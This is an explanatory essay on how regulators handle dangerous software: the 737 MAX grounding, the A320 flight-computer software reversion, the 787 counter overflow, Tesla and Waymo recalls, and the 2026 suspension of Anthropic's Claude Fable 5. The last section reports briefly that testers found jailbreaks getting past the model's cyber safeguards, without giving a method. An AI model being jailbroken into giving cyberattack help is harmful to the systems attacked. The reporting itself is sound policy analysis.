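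The next morning, Boeing showed Bahrami the overlaid flight paths of the two airplanes and told him that the Ethiopian airplane's flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to operate. He walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet". The FAA did so at 3 p.m. through a separate emergency order, not an airworthiness directive.

This reversed the usual arrangement, in which other countries rely on the state that approved the design. The other regulators disagreed with the FAA about how much evidence a grounding needs, and considered two similar crashes of a new airplane in five months enough. The Transportation Department's Inspector General later found that the FAA had waited to get and interpret better data and had not overruled its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. The agency therefore did not act in bad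 faith, but its caution was still misplaced. No more MAXs crashed during those three days, but the FAA could not have known that none would. In 2025, the agency grounded the MD-11 only four days after one lost an engine and crashed, before it knew the cause.

### What the 2020 directive required

The FAA published its proposed permanent fix in August 2020, took public comments, and issued the final directive in November. With the fleet on the ground, it could afford the slow process. The FAA listed six requirements:

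1. **New flight control software.** MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can't move the stabilizer so far that pilots are unable to hold the nose up with the control column.
2. **A revised flight manual.** New and rewritten crew procedures replaced the text of 2018.
3. **New display software.** This restored a warning that the two sensors disagree, which had not worked on most MAXs.
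4. **Rerouted wiring.** Operators had to separate wires to the stabilizer's motor so that a short circuit could not set it moving. This problem had nothing to do with the crashes, and engineers found it during the grounding.
5. **A sensor test.** Operators had to check the angle-of-attack sensors on each airplane.
6. **A readiness flight.** Each airplane had to make a test flight before it returned to service.

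The last two items address the weakness that the DC-10 case exposed by requiring somebody to show that each airplane worked, regardless of its paperwork. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. In January 2019, Boeing had proposed that they only read about the new version of MCAS. The FAA had agreed to evaluate that proposal on March 13, the day it ended up grounding the fleet.

#### How the FAA tested the new software

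Engineers and pilots first tested the software in simulators, where they could safely simulate a sensor failure. FAA and Boeing pilots then flew it on certification flights around the end of June 2020. In September, airline pilots of varying experience from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe tried the new procedures and training in a simulator near London. This tested the assumption about pilots far better than relying on a few experts' guesses.

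The FAA also formed a technical advisory board. According to a guide from Union College, such boards look for design features whose failure could be catastrophic and check whether the FAA's specialists reviewed every major issue.

The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Boeing and the FAA had originally misjudged this reaction time, so the company had an obvious interest in the result. The redesigned software depends much less on quick reactions, so the finding doesn't show that it is unsafe.

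Other regulators made their own decisions after the FAA approved the redesign. Brazil cleared the MAX within days, Canada and the European Union in January 2021, and China only in December 2021. Canada and the EU let pilots pull a circuit breaker to stop the control column from shaking during a false stall warning, a procedure the FAA did not adopt. These differences meant more work for Boeing and the airlines, but the redesign also received several independent reviews.

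### Boeing's role in certifying its own airplane

The FAA had approved MCAS in 2017 without fully understanding it. US law lets the agency delegate certification work to employees paid by the manufacturer, through a program called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing's engineers did most of the work of showing that the MAX met the rules and did not reveal critical details to the FAA, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

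During flight testing, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the stabilizer about four times as far as in the original design. Boeing submitted no certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but the engineers responsible for certification and the officials who approved pilot training told the Inspector General that they did not.

Boeing did not redo its failure analysis after the change either. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, it said that it had identified the case of one sensor giving false readings but, based on "engineering judgment", had not analyzed it. It had also treated repeated MCAS activations as no worse than a single one. The Lion Air crash involved both false readings from one sensor and repeated activations. Boeing nevertheless concluded that it had broken no rules, and a draft FAA review in February 2019 reached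 the same conclusion.

The Inspector General's 2021 audit found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the employees doing the FAA's work were independent enough, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Delegation is hard to avoid, because the manufacturer knows the design best and the FAA can't hire enough engineers to repeat all the work. But with delegation, the regulator may learn of a dangerous assumption only if the company chooses to mention it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue similarly against letting AI companies check their own work and propose outside auditors with access to confidential information.

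### The reform law and the defense of the process

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airplane's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The law also gives the agency a say in which company employees act on its behalf and penalizes managers who pressure them.

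The law also ordered a review of the risk method. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published it as *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). Its panel found that the method never fully accounts for uncertainty when it compares a result with the guidelines. The Columbian reports that the FAA had only one recognized expert in the method, and that the agency refused to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel. The refusal is hard to justify because that analysis prompted the review.

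Defenders of the system argue that it worked in the end. A five-person expert committee found the certification process effective but called for reforms, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. HSToday reports that the Inspector General found the FAA's steps after the crashes to be in line with its process for assessing risk. The final directive also removed the flaw.

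All of this seems true, but it defends the officials better than it defends the process. If the FAA followed its procedures and a second plane still crashed, the procedures allowed too much risk while everyone waited for the fix. One simple change would have been to put an end date on the interim remedy. Boeing's "six weeks-ish" would have run out in early January 2019. If the FAA had amended its directive to ban flights with the old software after that date, the MAX would have been grounded two months before the Ethiopian crash.

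## The Airbus A320 software reversion of November 2025

On November 28, 2025, EASA ordered airlines to replace the newest version of a flight-control program on Airbus A320-family jets with the previous version. The order affected around 6,000 airplanes. By December 1, fewer than 100 still needed the work, according to Airbus (2025). This is the aviation case closest to the rollback of an AI model, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

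The reversion went quickly because an approved earlier version already existed, Airbus knew which airplanes had the suspect version, and mechanics could check which version was running. It could go ahead before investigators had proved what went wrong, and they still have not proved it.

### The pitch-down over the Gulf

On October 30, 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the problem after four or five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The airplane lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These figures come from the NTSB's account, which the independent site NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces.

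The suspected cause was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC). On an A320, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The ELACs control the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons, which roll the airplane. Each airplane has two ELACs, and AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* explains that the system reconfigures itself if one fails. BEA thought the nose had probably dropped during a switchover between them.

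The airplane was 20 years old but had the newest ELAC software, L104. Airbus designed L104 to help prevent loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. It was developed for a program that brings features of the newer A350 to older jets. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), the program's brochure, describes software that keeps the autopilot working through more kinds of system failure, and software that limits how far a pilot can raise the nose after the normal protections are lost. Reverting to the earlier version therefore probably removed some protection against a different danger.

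### The solar radiation theory

Airbus explained that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A high-energy particle can strike a chip and flip one bit of stored data from 0 to 1 or back, which engineers call a single event upset. For example, if a computer stores the number 5 in binary and a particle flips the bit worth 4,096, the stored number becomes 4,101, and the program keeps running with the wrong value.

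Engineers have known for decades that radiation can corrupt data in aircraft computers. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defenses. Airliners don't use the radiation-hardened chips found in many satellites, because those are bigger, heavier and slower. Their memory typically corrects its own errors, but this doesn't protect data inside the processor. The main defense is to have several computers do the same calculation and compare the results. Software can also help. On the A380's landing gear system, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others.

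He suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that the software did not protect well enough. He says this is a guess, but it would explain how new software could make old hardware more vulnerable to radiation. It also fits Airbus's finding that earlier software on the same hardware did not have the problem.

The NTSB has been more cautious, calling the ELAC's software design a possible contributing factor, and its investigation remains open. Three passengers who sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, the company that makes the ELAC, dispute the radiation theory. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers note that the French investigators mentioned a switchover but not radiation. This objection seems weak, because corrupted data could have caused the switchover. But a flipped bit leaves no lasting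 damage on a chip, so investigators may never prove that a particle was responsible.

It also isn't clear from outside who wrote the faulty part. Thales told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*). This didn't matter for the directive, because Airbus holds the type certificate and had to provide the fix regardless of who wrote the code.

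### The order and the two remedies

On November 28, Airbus told operators in its alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), to reinstall the previous software, L103+, before the next flight, and warned that EASA would probably ground airplanes that missed the deadline. EASA issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) the same day, and it took effect at 23:59 UTC on November 29. From then on, an affected airplane could not fly until mechanics had done the work, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

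In the worst case described in EASA's directive, the elevator moves violently enough to exceed the strength of the airplane's structure. Nobody had died when EASA issued the directive, and the agency had only Airbus's preliminary assessment of a "possible contributing factor". The FAA had wanted much more evidence before it grounded the 737 MAX, but acting on a suspicion was surely easier when the remedy took a few hours.

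Among airplanes with L104, the alert covered the newer A320neo generation and only those older models that had upturned wingtips called sharklets or a particular function for reducing the load on the wings. Airbus did not explain why, though the possible structural damage presumably depends on the wing. The danger therefore came from particular combinations of software and airplane, which Airbus could list by modification number. EASA also prohibited airlines from changing any other airplane into one of these combinations.

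Mechanics had two ways to comply:

- **Loading the earlier software.** They read the part numbers of both ELACs, cut power to one, loaded L103+ into the other and read its part number again. Then they did the same with the computers reversed.
- **Replacing the computers.** Some ELACs can't accept new software on the airplane, and some airplanes lack the equipment to load it. There, mechanics took out both ELACs and installed two that already had L103+.

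Airbus estimated three hours of labor. About two-thirds of the airplanes needed only the software change, according to industry sources cited in CTV News' *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident*. The National (2025) reported that hundreds of others might need new hardware and be out of service for weeks. That forecast was too pessimistic, since airlines had finished more than 98 percent of the fleet within three days of the alert. By comparison, several DC-10s still lacked the voluntary cargo door changes after eight months.

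The FAA issued a matching emergency order on November 28. The published version, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), mostly requires operators to follow EASA's directive. The FAA estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 airplanes on the US register might need the work, at a labor cost of $255 each, but it had no figure for parts.

### What changed in 2026

EASA replaced the emergency order in July 2026, after a two-week public consultation. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) keeps the ban on L104 but lets operators install any later ELAC that Airbus approves for the airplane, without naming one. Daniels had assumed in May that Airbus would write a new version that restored the lost functions without the weakness. Until Airbus does, the older software remains the fix.

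EASA's new directive also required operators to amend their flight manuals within seven days. Airbus had said in its alert that it would revise the crew's documents to match the reinstalled software. After a rollback, instructions can still describe the removed version, so they need to be rolled back too.

Airbus can take its time because the interim remedy removed the suspect software. The FAA's 2018 order left MCAS on the 737 MAX. That aircraft had carried the software since it entered service, so there was no earlier version to go back to.

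### Why airlines could trust the older version

The part number of a loadable ELAC ends in 118 if it runs L104, the banned version, and in 117 if it runs L103+, the required one. Every approved copy under a part number contains the same code. The mechanic reads the number from the computer itself, which is much better evidence than the factory paperwork was for the Turkish DC-10. Airlines also keep records of the equipment and software on each airplane, so they could find most of the affected jets without opening them.

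A part number only identifies the software. Confidence that the software works comes from the process used to approve it. The main standard for that process is DO-178C, which the American standards organization RTCA published in 2011 together with an identical European version. It isn't a law, but regulators accept it as a way to show that software meets their rules. Developers first assign the software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Higher levels require more checks, and independent people must do more of them.

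At the higher levels, developers write down what the system must do, turn that into software requirements, break those into more detailed requirements, and write code for each. They record the links between these steps so that a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, or trace a piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. If no requirement justifies the code, the developers have to explain it or remove it.

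These links let developers analyze the impact of a change. Suppose they add a limit on how far the nose can rise. They would work through roughly these questions:

1. Which requirements, code and tests does the new limit touch directly?
2. Which other functions use a value that the new code alters?
3. Does the new code take processor time that another function needs?
4. Which tests do they therefore have to repeat, and which earlier results still stand?

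With a language model, nobody can answer the second question by following links, because no record connects a weight to a requirement.

But L104 came from an industry that works this way, and it still apparently had a dangerous flaw. Tracing shows that the code meets its requirements, but it can easily miss a requirement that nobody wrote. If Daniels is right about the missing protection, L104 could have passed every test because no test flipped the relevant bit.

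The case for L103+ therefore rested at least as much on experience. Airlines had already flown with this older version and it was already approved, whereas a new patch would have needed its own analysis and tests. Airbus still had to check that L103+ was acceptable on each configuration, and it told mechanics to disregard some of the parts catalog's restrictions on exchanging these computers until it could update the catalog.

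### The Boeing 787 counter that overflowed after 248 days

Airbus knew which A320 software was affected but could not be sure what had happened on the JetBlue flight. In an earlier defect on the Boeing 787, engineers knew both the cause and the exact point of failure.

In May 2015, the FAA warned that a 787 left powered on continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current electricity, and the pilots could then lose control. The software in each generator's control unit includes a counter that runs while the power is on. After 248 days the counter overflows, and the unit goes into a failsafe mode that cuts off its generator. IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Off Aircraft Power* reports that Boeing found the problem itself.

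The number 248 almost certainly comes from the way computers store whole numbers. A common format uses 32 bits, one of which marks the number as positive or negative. The remaining 31 bits can hold values up to 2³¹ − 1, and adding one more makes the stored number negative. If the counter goes up by one every hundredth of a second, it overflows after:

2³¹ hundredths of a second = 2,147,483,648 ÷ 100 = 21,474,836.48 seconds

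21,474,836.48 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 248.55 days

The FAA's directive gives the 248-day figure without this calculation, but other plausible counter designs don't match it. A counter counting thousandths of a second would overflow in less than 25 days, and one counting hundredths but using all 32 bits for positive numbers would last about 497 days.

Having four engine-driven generators did not protect against this failure, because if their control units had been switched on at the same time, all four would reach the limit and shut down together, in any phase of flight. Duplicate computers protect well against a stray particle, which hits only one of them, but not against a defect in shared software, because every computer runs a copy of it.

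Because the limit was known, the FAA could use a simple interim remedy. It ordered airlines to shut off the airplane's power at regular intervals, which restarts the counter from zero. This takes about an hour, according to AVweb's *FAA Mandates 787 Electrical Reboots*. Boeing then wrote new software that made the shutdowns unnecessary. The FAA proposed requiring it in 2017 and did so in 2018, three years after the first directive. Three years would have been far too long to rely on the 737 MAX's interim procedure, but airlines flying the 787 only had to keep count of the days.

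## Recalls of driving software at Tesla and Waymo

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot software did too little to keep drivers attentive. Two years later, Waymo recalled its driverless taxis because they were driving past stopped school buses. Both companies sent new software to nearly every car over the air, so the cars didn't have to visit a garage. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates vehicle safety, later opened inquiries into whether the fixes had worked.

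Airlines reinstalled earlier software on the A320 that they had already flown, whereas Tesla and Waymo had to write new software to change how their cars behave in traffic. Driving software relies partly on neural networks, which learn from examples, as chatbots do. Like the A320's part numbers, a version number identifies the installed software but doesn't show whether the car will now wait for a school bus.

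### What American vehicle law requires

No federal agency approves a car's design before the car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes if a problem appears later. Under sections 30118 to 30120 of title 49 of the US Code, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify NHTSA and the owners. It must also provide a free remedy by repairing the vehicle, replacing it or refunding the price, less depreciation.

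NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative, demand documents and, after hearing the manufacturer's side, order a recall. But the manufacturer can contest the order in court, so NHTSA usually presses the manufacturer until it agrees to a "voluntary" recall. If NHTSA doubts that a remedy worked, it opens an investigation called a recall query and can order the manufacturer to do more.

A vehicle recall binds the manufacturer, whereas an airworthiness directive binds operators. This puts the duty and cost of a fix on the company best able to design it, but federal law generally lets private owners keep driving unrepaired cars, so defective cars can stay on the road for years.

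A company that quietly fixes a defect must still report it. After Tesla released an earlier Autopilot update without a recall, NHTSA asked whether it would file one or explain why it didn't have to, according to Teslarati. The filing matters because it creates a public record of the defect and the fix.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and adjusts its speed to traffic, but the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). After two months of meetings with the agency, Tesla filed a recall stating that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings.

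The agency's later letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists five changes:

1. Drivers could choose to turn on Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also switch off the cruise control, so the car would slow noticeably.
2. The car checked the driver's attention more strictly when approaching traffic controls off the highway.
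3. It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
4. Drivers lost Autopilot for a week if the system had forced it off three or five times for inattention, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera.
5. On two models, the attention warning became larger and moved higher on the screen.

These fixes changed rules, controls and driver alerts without retraining the networks that recognize the road, so NHTSA could check much of the remedy by testing cars.

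#### The inquiry into the remedy

NHTSA opened a recall query on April 25, 2024, less than five months after Tesla filed the recall. The agency had counted 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path. Six involved a loss of traction, and five followed an accidental steering override, a problem the update was meant to address.

When the agency's engineers ran tests with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The single-pull setting was off by default on cars that received the update in the field, and drivers could switch it on or off, even while driving.

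NHTSA was also concerned that Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring in the third item, so the remedy in use differed slightly from the one first released. Tesla had also released separate updates for skidding on wet roads and for crashes in turn lanes, and the agency wanted to know why these weren't part of the recall. When software changes every few weeks, a manufacturer can accidentally undo or weaken its own fix.

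Two million cars would have some crashes even with a good remedy, so twenty crashes don't show that this one failed. NHTSA needed crash rates, so it asked Tesla for the miles driven with Autopilot each week, separately for cars with and without the remedy. It also asked how many warnings drivers had received, and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the single-pull setting would prevent. The agency depended on Tesla for most of this information.

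The inquiry appears to be still open more than two and a half years later, with no published finding on whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) does show that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, received it.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's taxis have no driver, so it could not fix a problem by adding a warning for the driver. Waymo also owns every affected car, which makes it both the manufacturer and the operator.

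In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed its school-bus problem to an interaction between two features. Its software had long been designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This hadn't caused the problem until a new release, dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. A car could then stop correctly for a school bus with its red lights flashing, wrongly classify itself as being in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the road.

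The first known case was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove past its extended stop arm. Waymo's monitoring caught the incident, but the company only later recognized what had happened. NHTSA began investigating on October 17 because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Schools supplied much of the other evidence. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

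Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On October 30 a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and all 3,067 cars had it by November 17. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo's filing doesn't specify whether engineers made this change by rewriting a rule, retraining a network or both. It mentions "successful validation" without describing the tests.

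Waymo filed the school-bus recall in December, after it had finished the repair. It had also fixed the software before filing its May 2025 recall, which covered versions from before a November 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Fixing a danger before doing the paperwork is plainly better than waiting, but it meant that NHTSA had no opportunity to examine the school-bus fix before Waymo relied on it. The law didn't require Waymo to give NHTSA that opportunity.

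#### The violations that followed

Waymo believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance", according to *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025). The Austin school district disagreed, writing in a letter quoted by GovTech that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pickup and drop-off times until the cars could obey the law.

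The district's buses carry cameras, so it had better evidence than most critics of a software update. Education Week (2026) reports that the cameras recorded further violations after the recall, and that the total had reached 23 when the NTSB opened its own investigation on January 23, 2026. The NTSB is examining incidents on January 12 and 14, about two months after Waymo finished updating its cars.

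On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It had found that most of the school-bus incidents it knew of happened after the fix. This is worrying, but the fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was probably much longer than the period before. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, most would have happened after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. If the fleet also grew, the rate per mile would have fallen even further. NHTSA has not published the figures needed for this calculation.

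Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) on the website Bot Mutiny. That is some evidence of improvement, though a citation requires somebody to report the violation and the police to act on it.

Waymo may also have fixed the defect it reported, and the later incidents may have had another cause. It defined the defect narrowly, as cars driving on after stopping or starting to stop for a bus, and attributed 12 citations to it, the last on November 14. The school district counted cars that passed stopped buses, whatever the cause. A regulator ordering a fix to an AI model should likewise define the hazard by the dangerous result, because the developer's explanation of the cause may be incomplete and it is hard to verify that retraining has removed a behavior in every situation.

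### Waymo's recalls of 2026

Waymo filed at least four more recalls in 2026. The first followed an incident on April 20, when an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down, but still drove in. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive during periods of flood risk. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls these restrictions an interim remedy and says the final one is still in development. NHTSA replied that Waymo must amend its report to describe an actual remedy.

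The restriction did not change any learned component. A regulator can check it by comparing the cars' locations with the map, which is much easier than testing whether the cars now recognize dangerous water. That test would require many different floods.

The second recall concerned freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working, and Waymo imposed restrictions again. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

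This remedy was broader than the one for school buses. Waymo improved the software's recognition of construction zones, a task that usually depends on learned components. It also had the software give more priority to avoiding these zones and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Outside the software, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and made more help available from remote staff. It began returning cars to freeways on June 25.

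The problem came back within months. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's next freeway recall lists eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Nobody was hurt. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It is still working on a permanent fix.

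California's ban is the closest thing in these cases to grounding an aircraft. NHTSA could investigate whether Waymo's June remedy was adequate, but the state agency could keep Waymo off freeways while the company found a better one. The state agency didn't have to identify the cause first, and anyone could see whether Waymo complied.

Waymo filed its other November recall the same day, after a crash at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the software update for this recall on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The public accounts don't identify which part of the software the update changed.

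### Whether fast updates are safer than garage repairs

Manufacturers can fairly reply that updating a whole fleet quickly is safer than repairing cars at a garage. A garage repair helps only if the owner brings the car in, and some never do. After the school-bus violations, Waymo updated every affected car in 12 days, and it applied its flood restrictions in one day. Sending a partly effective fix immediately still prevents some accidents, and the company can send a better one later.

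The clearest change to a learned component in any of these cases was to Tesla's Smart Summon, which lets an owner move a parked car remotely. Tesla sent six updates to address low-speed collisions, and the last, in November 2025, added object detection from a separate neural network, according to Electrek. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2026 without a recall. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that it did so because incidents were rare and minor. The agency said closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed, so it didn't certify that the new network worked.

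Fixes to more dangerous features need stronger evidence. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that drivers must still supervise, after nine crashes linked to poor visibility. Tesla had updated the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly, but CBT News reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine. NHTSA (2026) plans to examine the new detection system and its warnings, and establish which cars can receive it. Checking a fix against the crashes that prompted it is a sensible minimum, since one that would have left most of them unchanged is inadequate.

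Defending Waymo's overall record, its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told Axios that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If so, taking every Waymo off the road over school buses might have caused more injuries than it prevented. But Waymo could instead have avoided schools at the hours the district named and kept operating elsewhere, as it later kept operating on city streets after leaving the freeways.

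These updates can also spread new defects quickly. The August 2025 release that caused the school-bus problem reached most of Waymo's fleet by mid-September, and the first known violation came about a week later. Unlike a mechanic's botched repair, which endangers one car, a bad update can endanger thousands at once. Companies that can update a whole fleet in days have good reason to try every release, including fixes, on a few cars first.

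## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license to let any foreign person use the model. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut the model off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new safety classifier.

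In effect, the government had grounded a hosted AI model. The order affected every user within hours and led to a fix in under three weeks. But the department used a law meant to restrict foreign access to technology, and its letter to Anthropic did not specify the danger or the fix. On the public evidence, the danger was probably minor.

### From release to return

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defending important software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using that ability.

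Testers quickly found ways, called jailbreaks, to get past some of those safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, who wrote that his team had a jailbreak within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes use it for multi-step tasks.

Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that led to the order. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and provides it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak himself.

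David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Sacks' account in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Amodei declined. Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow problem. The accounts differ, but both could be true, since a company might well refuse to withdraw its best product on verbal evidence.

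Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required a license for either Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "until further notice". After daily talks, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

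The version with fewer safeguards came back first, but Lutnick knew who would be using it. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he wrote that the safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners". He also exempted those partners' foreign employees.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The order still allowed American citizens and permanent residents to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them in real time. A user's internet address shows roughly where they are, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

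Business customers made this even harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, points out that companies build these models into their own tools, which send requests automatically. A check at login would miss a foreign employee whose request came through one of those tools. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build any check. It kept its older models available, including Claude Opus 4.8.

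With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have asked users for identity documents and kept serving Americans. That would have done little for safety, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. If Fable 5 was dangerous, shutting it down worldwide was a better remedy than the one Lutnick had written.

The shutdown also took a tool away from people defending computer systems. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of Parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss hurt the cyber capabilities of American allies. The Airbus A320 reversion probably had a similar drawback, since the older software lacked some newer protections, but airlines could keep flying.

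### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can privately inform a single company that a particular export now needs a license. These "is informed" letters take effect without public comment, and the bureau had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

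The rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including China and Russia. But his order covered citizens of every country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, and he did not say which military-intelligence uses he meant.

A more basic problem is that people who use Fable 5 receive answers but never see its weights. The law treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes using the model as access to a capability without possession of the technology. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The rules for foreigners inside the United States also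 exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories do this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers a different theory, that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon is itself controlled technology. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than it would justify banning a whole model.

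Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the legal framework at least plausible. But he points out that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if existing law clearly covered it.

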